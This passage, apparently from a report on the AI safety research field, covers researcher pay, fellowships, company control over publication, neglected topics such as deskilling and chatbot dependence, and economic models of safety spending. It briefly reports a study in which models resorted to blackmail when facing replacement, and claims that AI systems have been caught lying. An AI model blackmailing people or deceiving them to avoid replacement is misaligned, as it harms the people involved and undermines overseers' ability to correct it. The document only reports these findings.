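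Most safety researchers probably work outside the frontier AI companies. On McAleese's list of technical staff, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ 85 of 604 people, or 14 per cent. Replacing those 85 with the 373 safety staff that Olson reportedly counted at the frontier companies raises the companies' share to 42 per cent. That is probably too high, because some of the 373 do no research and McAleese's list leaves out many academics.

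### Pay, access and influence

The gap in pay is easiest to see in London. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered at least £250,000. For similar work, such as testing whether models behave differently when observed, the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* offered most recruits £85,000–95,000, plus about £13,000 a year in pension contributions. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a rough guide to academic pay, although its research associates are often more junior and don't necessarily work on safety.

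In the United States, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* and FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* show a similar gap between a company and a nonprofit.

| Employer | Location | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | London | £250,000–270,000 |
| AI Security Institute | London | £85,000–95,000 (up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates) |
| Alan Turing Institute | London | £45,505–51,465 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | $295,000–500,000, plus equity |
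| FAR.AI | Berkeley or remote | $120,000–190,000 |

Ryan Kidd of MATS said in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that safety researchers at frontier companies earn as much as they would working on capabilities there, but would earn less at a nonprofit. Some nonprofits try to compete on pay, and Kidd believed that METR paid more than $300,000 for most of its jobs.

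Companies also offer work that doesn't exist elsewhere. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that nobody outside a frontier company can study the job of building safeguards into a product. Engineers in that job have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Anthropic's job posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* also lists assessing new models before release and running experiments that inform the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

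Research inside a company can reach the product quickly. A participant in Anthropic's fellowship found a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks using only a handful of example attacks. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the stricter safeguards it later put on its models.

Government jobs offer some of the same advantages. The AI Security Institute's staff see several companies' models before release, review the companies' safety arguments and have what the institute calls ample compute. They may see a wider range of unreleased models than anyone at Anthropic. But they depend on the companies' cooperation and can only advise on releases, which the companies' managers decide.

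### The way in through fellowships

Many people enter the field through a fellowship, which pays them to do a few months of research under an experienced mentor. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, mentors reviewed 804 of them, and 126 (5.7 per cent of applicants) received offers. Language models did much of the earlier screening and scoring, so nearly two-thirds of applicants were out before any mentor considered them.

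For experimental research, which attracted the most applicants, research skill made up half of the score. MATS multiplied the research skill score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was far from the chosen topics, so an outstanding researcher from a distant field could lose 20 of 100 points. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start quickly, but it favours those who already work on established problems.

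Anthropic's own fellowship lasts four months. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gives the stipend as $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. That rate is higher than the most FAR.AI offers a research scientist. MATS will pay $6,400 a month in its winter 2027 programme, equivalent to about $77,000 a year, plus housing and meals. Technical fellows at MATS can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute, and Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000.

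Anthropic funds its fellows but doesn't give them full access to the company. It tells applicants that they will mainly use outside tools, such as open models and the interfaces any customer can pay for. Their position is closer to a well-funded academic's than to an employee's.

The fellowship is also an effective way to recruit safety researchers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts then joined Anthropic to work on safety. Even if only 150 had finished, that would make more than 50 recruits. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at the company in September 2025, so either his figure was too low or the team has grown very fast. Kidd said Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling every year, which supports the second explanation.

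Fellows from other programmes more often join nonprofits. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80 per cent of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The compiler classified the profiles quickly and found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, so 80 per cent is probably too high. MATS now reports a figure of 75 per cent for its alumni from before 2026.

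### The skills in short supply

Organisations struggle to fill jobs even though thousands of people apply for fellowships. The people MATS interviewed most often said they lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. The remaining juniors never get the experience they need to become senior. The interviewees also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick a promising question and decide when to drop it.

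AI agents are making the shortage worse. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's bad code, while beginners tend to accept it and have to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

By spring 2026, the AI safety field lacked information security experts, senior operations staff and people who understand both AI and government, as well as researchers. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills, but very few programmes taught them. According to *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, almost all entry programmes train researchers, despite broad agreement that other careers are more neglected. Experienced people from other professions also find it hard to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described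 joining it as the most complicated career change they had made.

The shortage of supervisors makes the pay gap more harmful to nonprofits. When a company hires the only senior researcher in a small group, it also leaves the group's junior researchers without a supervisor. Company staff make up for some of this lost supervision by mentoring MATS fellows, which helps train more researchers but also gives the companies influence over what newcomers learn to work on.

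### Control over questions and publication

An employer influences research first by choosing the questions. In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them, much as doctoral students often do. A company can also move established researchers to other work. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not safety research, but safety teams are no better protected, as OpenAI showed when it disbanded its Superalignment team.

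Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made publication harder. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues a paper was worth publishing.

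A delay of this kind mostly affects capabilities research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. This allegation is more serious for safety because finding weaknesses in models is a large part of a safety researcher's job.

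DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it gave the affected developer time to fix the flaws before publication. Because the scientists were anonymous and the papers are unpublished, outsiders can't tell who is right about any particular paper.

Companies control safety test results in the same way. In 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public and released a six-page safety document three weeks later. The public had to wait for the company to release anything its safety staff had found. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that the document lacked detail about outside testing. Google would not confirm whether the AI Security Institute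 had taken part in the testing. DeepMind defended its testing and reporting.

### Equity and resignations

Employees with shares can lose a lot of money by speaking out. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

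Dropping such a clause removes the threat, but former employees who keep shares still have a financial interest in the company. If a researcher leaves with $2 million in shares and then issues a public warning that lowers the share price by 5 per cent, the researcher loses $100,000, even if the company does nothing in response.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He thought it was reasonable for a company to limit publication somewhat, but found OpenAI's limits too restrictive for his own work.

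The most widely noticed resignation came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns. Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

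Two people still employed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treats this as what set the resignation apart from earlier ones. The two employees either did not expect to lose their jobs or were willing to, and neither would be consistent with Anthropic having frightened its staff into silence.

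An automatically generated summary in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) says Anthropic acknowledged the risks and admitted that it lacked a clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown.

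Public resignations are a poor guide to how much employers influence research, because they reveal only the people who object. A researcher who drops a question that is awkward for their employer leaves no record, and may not notice doing it. Hinton was concerned about this kind of self-censorship when he turned down Google's offer to stay and work on safety.

### The comparison with tobacco

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known case that industry money distorts AI research in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They compared the way large technology companies fund universities with the way tobacco companies once did. In both industries, they argued, funding helps a company look responsible, influence what academics study and find sympathetic experts to promote. If honest researchers already disagree, a company need not corrupt anybody, because it can give more money to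 those whose work suits it.

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that modern AI research needs data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to work at the frontier need those companies' goodwill. They would need it even if the companies gave universities no money.

AI companies often publish evidence that their products are dangerous. In this respect they differ from tobacco companies, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harm their products did. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies would resort to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or had conflicting goals.

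Such findings may still serve a company's interests. A frightening result can make a model look powerful, and it supports the case for more safety research of the kind the company already does. Industry influence is therefore more likely to affect which remedies researchers pursue than whether they report danger. In product work, as MATS describes it, a safeguard has to leave the model's other abilities intact, so a company would be unlikely to adopt a method that made a model much safer but noticeably worse at coding. A company also has no commercial reason to pay for research into whether it should stop developing AI.

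Whittaker's argument also applies to researchers outside the companies, because they too depend on the companies for access. Some still publicize the problems they find. FAR.AI boasts in a job advertisement that it found major problems in an Anthropic model on the day of its release, and also says that it has worked with OpenAI on safeguards. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but researchers can't use them to check what a company does with an unreleased system.

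A better test would compare what safety researchers with and without company ties conclude about the same question, such as whether a particular safeguard works. It would have to include the papers that companies held back, which is the hardest part to arrange.

### Whether to join a frontier company

People who favour joining AI companies argue that the companies will build advanced AI anyway and will otherwise hire staff who worry less about safety. Safety researchers inside a company can influence colleagues they see every day, and they learn things that are useful later in government or at a nonprofit. They can also report problems that no outsider would notice, such as the Superalignment team's shortage of compute.

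Opponents reply that a respected safety team makes a company look more careful than it is. That reputation helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules, even if managers ignore the team's recommendations. Some critics have therefore asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at frontier companies, or at least to warn applicants about the companies' records.

Critics also accuse safety researchers of speeding up the AI race and bringing the chatbot boom forward by years. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted better language models partly so that people could talk to them about human values and correct them. Other companies learned from GPT-3 what large models could do, and training on human feedback later made such models easier to sell.

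Nobody can say by how many years. Google was already holding back working chatbots, and without OpenAI it might have waited longer, but somebody would probably have released one eventually.

There is little evidence that safety programmes now send many people into capabilities research. In a 2024 analysis by MATS, three alumni from its earlier cohorts said they worked on capabilities. Two were helping to train new models at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work, and the third was involved with start-ups meant to improve safety. The analysis covers only alumni who replied to the survey, and it is now old.

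The complaint that working at an AI company speeds up AI development applies mainly to people who build more capable models, and much less to those who test them. The complaint that employees lend their employer credibility applies more to well-known safety researchers, because hiring one may do a lot for a company's reputation, while hiring another engineer does little.

Researchers can withdraw that credibility by leaving. Coxon's warning spread partly because he had worked at both of the companies he accused. An outsider saying the same thing would probably have had a much smaller audience. But a researcher can resign from a company in protest only once, and then has no say in how it tests its next model.

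## Which safety problems are studied and which are neglected

The leading AI companies concentrate their published safety research on training models to behave well and testing them before release. They publish far less about what happens once people rely on the models for medical advice or companionship. Universities neglect some of these subjects almost as much. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but nobody has properly tested them.

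### Five companies and six universities

The most detailed comparison is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, in which Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by searching a database of scholarly work for terms such as "language model" and "GPT" and adding publications from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then used a keyword search, followed by a check with one of OpenAI's models, to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability.

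They defined safety broadly, as any work that finds or reduces harm or makes models more reliable, before or after release. A language model then put each paper into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation, which measures a model's abilities, flaws and risks
- alignment, which includes work on deception
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias, meaning unfair treatment of particular groups
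- privacy and security
- the safety of AI agents, alone or in groups
- policy and governance
- risks after release, such as addictiveness, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)

Each paper counted toward only one category. Several on sycophancy and persuasion were counted under alignment or elsewhere, so the last category looks somewhat smaller than it should.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers by author, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers, 255 of them (about 17 per cent) on safety, and the universities produced 3,578, 438 of them (about 12 per cent) on safety. However, the companies probably kept more of their capabilities research secret.

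The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, and research on both grew quickly. Their work on bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues write that only academics still pay attention to it. Only about 15 to 35 per cent of the testing papers dealt substantively with models after release, with little difference between companies and universities. This range is rough because the two AI models used to classify the papers left many unclassified.

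Tests before release can miss many problems because a model's behaviour depends on the product around it. For example, a business that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model may leave out safeguards that OpenAI includes in ChatGPT. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely such businesses use safeguards or how well those safeguards work.

The companies' choices also influence other researchers. The companies' papers received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind's papers alone received 69,453 citations, nearly as many as the papers from all six universities combined.

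### Medicine, finance and persuasion

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not only those about safety, for words related to high-stakes uses and risks. They found matches in 67 company papers (4 per cent) and 217 university papers (6 per cent). For companies and universities, the table gives the number of papers on each subject and their share of the group's generative AI papers.

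| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

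The companies trail the universities most in research on medicine and misinformation. Hallucinations and other errors, which customers notice and complain about, made up twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities'. Both groups devoted the same tiny share of their papers to persuasion and similar behaviour, and none of those papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

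The 4 per cent is a share of papers on all aspects of generative AI, including subjects such as making models faster. As a share of safety papers alone, the figure is about 16 per cent. Strauss and colleagues report what proportion of the papers on each subject they classed as safety, from 18 per cent for finance to 94 per cent for copyright. Applying those proportions to the table gives about 110 of the 693 safety papers that companies and universities produced.

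The search also missed papers. For medicine, it looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have overlooked a study of cancer diagnosis that used none of them. But the choice of words can't fully explain the gaps. Even if the search missed four out of five company papers on persuasion and similar behaviour, their true share would be only 2 per cent.

### Deskilling and addiction

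Technical researchers have paid even less attention to deskilling, which means losing a skill because AI does the work, and to chatbot addiction, according to *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026). Chalkidis and Søgaard first searched the technical reports and similar documents that seven leading American and Chinese developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. The developers wrote about discrimination from the beginning and paid more attention to hacking and weapons in the last two years, but they said very little about harm to users' thinking or mental health.

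Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the main machine-learning and language conferences. In 2025, these conferences published about 18,000 papers, of which more than 2,000 concerned safety and only ten concerned cognitive or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found a similar imbalance in the risks that developers report. Discrimination and toxic language made up 44 per cent of them, while overreliance and loss of human agency made up less than 2 per cent. That developers still mention bias often complicates the claim that companies have lost interest in it. Companies may now check for it routinely without publishing much new research on it.

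There is more research than these ten papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not check their conference search by hand, and people who study deskilling often publish in medicine, education or psychology. One study Chalkidis and Søgaard cite found that doctors became substantially worse at colonoscopies after regularly using an AI assistant. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI did better on data-science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills they were supposed to be learning. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

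Heavy use may not have caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that much of the evidence has this weakness and that many studies rely on people's own reports. The harm could be smaller than they fear, but it is plausible enough to deserve more than ten papers in 18,000, especially from the technical researchers who could change how the models behave. For instance, they could design a model to prompt a student to attempt a problem before it gives the answer.

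### How a problem can stay neglected as the field grows

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. This growth added little research on deskilling, because most new papers are about subjects that are already popular.

Suppose researchers publish 300 papers a year on jailbreaks and five on emotional dependence on chatbots. The table shows how these numbers change if both triple, and if papers on dependence double every year while papers on jailbreaks grow by 20 per cent a year.

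| | Jailbreak papers | Dependence papers | Dependence's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 5 | 1.6% |
| If both triple | 900 | 15 | 1.6% |
| Three years of faster growth for dependence | 518 | 40 | 7% |
| Eight years of faster growth for dependence | 1,290 | 1,280 | 50% |

If both triple, the total rises by 610 papers, of which 600 are about jailbreaks. A funder who looked only at the total, or at the growth rate of each subject, would see nothing wrong. The problem may also have grown faster than the research. If ten times as many people now use chatbots for companionship, there is less research per user despite three times as many papers.

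Research on dependence would need many years of unusually fast growth to catch up with research on jailbreaks. That is hard to achieve, because a popular subject already has the supervisors, datasets and standard tests that newcomers need. Dependence may not need as many papers as jailbreaks, though, since fifteen good papers might be enough for some problems but not others.

Research on AI takeover is also a small part of the field. The main machine-learning conferences accepted thousands of safety papers in eight years, but only nine were on control. People who worry about takeover and people who worry about deskilling can therefore both say that the field's growth has brought little work on the problems that concern them.

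### Possible reasons for the gaps

AI companies hold most of the data needed to study harm in everyday use. They can see what people ask, how the model replies and when something goes wrong. Outsiders rely on press reports and a few public collections of chats. This helps explain why universities publish so little on these subjects, but not why companies don't publish more.

Strauss and colleagues think companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publish research on harm from their products. If a company published a study showing that its chatbot made teenagers dependent, parents suing the company could use it in court. Character.AI already faces lawsuits over bots that allegedly were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues also observe that companies' reports on harm deal almost entirely with malicious users. This fits the legal explanation,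 because a company can blame a fraudster for a scam but can hardly blame a customer for using the product as intended. However, these reasons may not fully explain the neglect, since universities don't sell chatbots and devoted the same tiny share of their papers to persuasion and similar behaviour.

The difficulty of the experiments explains the universities' record better. To find out whether a model produces hate speech, a researcher can send it thousands of requests and have another program score the answers. Finding out whether it makes accountants worse at their jobs means recruiting accountants, giving the model to half of them, and testing both groups without it months later. Chalkidis and Søgaard add that academics need to publish often and so prefer problems where they expect quick progress. But difficulty is a poor excuse for the companies, which could easily afford such trials.

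Regulation may also affect what companies study, since they have to deal with harms that existing laws cover, such as discrimination and illegal content. Academics may then follow the companies, which have more money and computing power. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of a possible catastrophe and so draws attention away from products and their users. Donors who share that concern could reinforce the effect.

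None of these explanations has been tested. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that theirs rest heavily on their own perception and need further study. Strauss and colleagues found in a statistical test that company papers were more likely than university papers to be among the most-cited 1 per cent, even after allowing for their subjects, but the test could not show why the companies chose those subjects.

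China may soon provide evidence of whether regulation affects which safety problems developers study. In 2026, its regulators issued rules for human-like AI services that include assessments of mental risk and limits on usage time. If Chinese developers start publishing research on addiction and American developers don't, the rules will probably be part of the reason.

Giving outsiders access to usage records would test whether a lack of data is keeping universities from studying everyday harm. Strauss and colleagues propose that academics receive limited samples with privacy protections and that accredited auditors see more. Companies that shared records would get legal protection, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. If academics then produced many more studies of everyday harm, the lack of data was the obstacle. The difficulty of the experiments or academics'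 own preferences would be a better explanation if they kept writing about jailbreaks.

### Whether loss of control should come first

Some researchers would accept these gaps in order to concentrate on loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, fears that advanced AI will have dangerous goals that nobody can detect. In an interview quoted by Prospect, he said that people were already catching AI systems in lies that their instructions and training goals did not call for. If a much more capable system took control, nobody could correct the mistake. By contrast, companies already have legal and commercial reasons to fix a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. This argument is weaker for deskilling, because users may not notice it until they have lost the skill.

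Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to defining safety research by its most extreme risk. They think this excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons and misleads the public into thinking the field studies only that risk. People who doubt predictions of catastrophe may then resist safety measures in general.

One review sorted 383 papers from before November 2023 by kind of risk, to show how broad the field already is. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes AI that resists correction. The search terms partly explain this result, because they included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and "robust" is a common word in ordinary work on noisy data. Someone who fears an AI takeover could instead conclude from the same result that the field is broad enough already and that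 the smallest group needs more people.

Existential risk was a neglected subject until recently. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that no technical research agenda known to its writers discussed existential risk at length. It set out to fill that gap and explicitly left many other safety problems aside. It also noted that most work relevant to human survival helps with smaller problems too.

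In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They would make it central and treat alignment as only one of a broad set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a company that aligns its own model perfectly will not protect anyone from a criminal who uses a different one.

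In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to American infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. A power company could become more resilient by training its staff to run the grid by hand. It could then keep supplying electricity if its AI failed, whether the cause was a bug, a hacker or a model pursuing its own goals.

Kapoor and colleagues give no figures to support their claim that resilience is the most neglected defence, and they made it while announcing a nonprofit that will work on resilience. The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants for "AI resilience" may make the area less neglected.

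This dispute depends largely on how quickly AI could overwhelm human institutions, which can't be settled by counting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate, superintelligent species. They expect the slow pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects, giving people time to notice and repair failures. If Kokotajlo is right, people may not have that time, and trained staff at the power company would not help much against a superintelligence.

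But the two sides compete for researchers less than the argument suggests. A psychologist who studies dependence on chatbots would rarely be much use on an interpretability team, and most interpretability researchers have never run a trial with human subjects. Money and government attention are easier to move between the two fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both sides by addressing misuse, malfunctions and AI's wider effects on society together.

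### Problems between safety and ethics

Some problems get little attention because researchers are split into two groups, one working on AI safety and the other on AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Only the safety papers used words connected with catastrophic risk or backdoor attacks, and only the ethics papers used words connected with racial disparity, facial recognition or people's inability to challenge an automated decision. Both groups studied how to explain a model's decisions and how to give it human values.

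They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's ideas, and concluded that 95.4 per cent hardly did so. The exact figure is uncertain because the two researchers agreed only moderately with the model when they scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with it improved after they had read its reasons. But the separation between the fields is hard to doubt, since 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

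This separation does harm when one group's solution causes a problem that the other group studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would miss this bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study systematically how such safeguards interact and whom they harm when they conflict, but few have tried so far. Of the 59 papers that combined the two fields most closely, none dealt with protecting models against attack.

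Research also neglects the risks from groups of AI systems. An agent may pass every safety test by itself, yet thousands of copies could share a weakness and fail on the same day. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field considered such risks. Strauss and colleagues found research on the safety of agents "notably absent" from the companies' publications up to March 2025, although the use of agents was already booming.

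## How large the safety share should be and how to raise it

When asked how much safety research would be enough, Hinton usually says one-third. No one has derived that fraction from evidence. Economists have since estimated how much it would be worth spending to avoid a catastrophe. In 2026, several groups proposed rules that would raise safety's share by law or agreement.

### The call for one-third

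In 2024, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). They addressed public funders as well as companies, and by including ethical use they gave safety a broad meaning. Hinton later applied the fraction to computing power rather than budgets.

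The number of researchers a company would have to move to safety work depends heavily on how safety is defined. The invented company with 250 research staff employs 60 people on safety in the broad sense and 20 in the narrow sense. If a third of its researchers had to work on safety, it would need 83, so it would have to move 23 people under the broad definition and 63 under the narrow one.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that companies were spending vast sums on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They also thought some safety problems needed research breakthroughs and would not go away as models improved. These are reasons to spend more on safety, but they don't show why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

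### What five more units would buy

Suppose a company divides 100 units of research compute into 5 for safety and 95 for capability. Moving 5 units from capability to safety would double safety's compute and reduce capability's by just over 5 per cent.

Results usually grow more slowly than compute, because researchers run their most promising experiments first. A simple way to model this is to assume that results grow with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the results. The table shows what successive moves of 5 units would achieve under this assumption.

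| Safety's units | Change in safety results | Change in capability results |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10 | +41% | −2.7% |
| From 10 to 15 | +22% | −2.8% |
| From 30 to 35 | +8% | −3.6% |
| From 50 to 55 | +5% | −5.1% |

The first move gains much more than it gives up, but the last is worthwhile only if safety matters more than capability. Someone who values a 1 per cent gain in safety results as much as a 1 per cent gain in capability results should stop at 50 units. Someone who values the safety gain half as much should devote one-third to safety. A company that stays at 5 units acts as if the capability gain were worth 19 times as much as the safety gain, which makes sense only if the danger is small or safety research does little to reduce it.

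This arithmetic assumes that returns diminish at the same rate on both sides, that safety researchers have useful experiments waiting, and that the company acts on what they find. If the researchers have run out of good ideas, the extra 5 units achieve nothing. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervisors, for example, people first had to find a problem with a clear score, so compute was not the obstacle.

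Safety research may also need time more than compute. A team with ten times as many chips can't observe a year of a model's use in five weeks. Amodei similarly argues for pacing, saying that investing in risk prevention is not enough if capabilities advance too quickly for prevention to keep up.

Access to stronger models can also matter. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This was a reasonable argument for waiting, but it is much weaker now that models do both. In any case, the first move in the table would delay stronger models very little, adding about ten days to the time a year's progress takes.

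### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

Economists can also start from the value of the lives at stake. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the figure of about $10 million per life that US government agencies apply when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent and led Americans to reduce their economic activity by nearly 4 per cent of GDP.

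Jones's rule for the best level of spending is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of a life is measured in years of average consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

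Effectiveness and risk change as people spend more, so Jones also solves a fuller model. In its baseline, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With no weight given to future generations, the best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade.

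| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 10% | about 40% |

Jones gives the results for 0.5 and 1 per cent, and the other two follow from the same equation. A risk of 10 per cent is the lower end of Hinton's range. If the risk is below about 0.24 per cent, the best amount to spend is zero.

Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged more than 8 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in most cases. Spending was not worthwhile when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In Jones's earlier draft, the best level was still 8.3 per cent when he halved the value of a life to $5 million.

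Effectiveness is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much safety each dollar buys. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) asked for this number and pointed out that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse each other of increasing it. If even some of these accusations are right, more money could increase the risk.

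Jones's figures also can't be read directly as a share of AI research. In his model, money can go to anything that lowers the risk, which might include defences against engineered viruses or compensation for developing AI more slowly. But the sums are so large that the comparison is still useful. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than 150 times what donors expect to give to AI safety worldwide in 2026. One per cent of world output would be slightly more than the world spends on AI chips and data centres. Even if Jones's figures were ten times too high, current spending would still look low.

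Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that even at the low risks Yann LeCun accepts, which they set at about 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But their comparison assumes that this payment guarantees a good outcome. Their figure is therefore the most that people should pay for certainty, which safety research does not offer.

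### Gan's model of where the compute comes from

Gan models one company that starts by giving 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. As in Gan's model of racing companies, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month.

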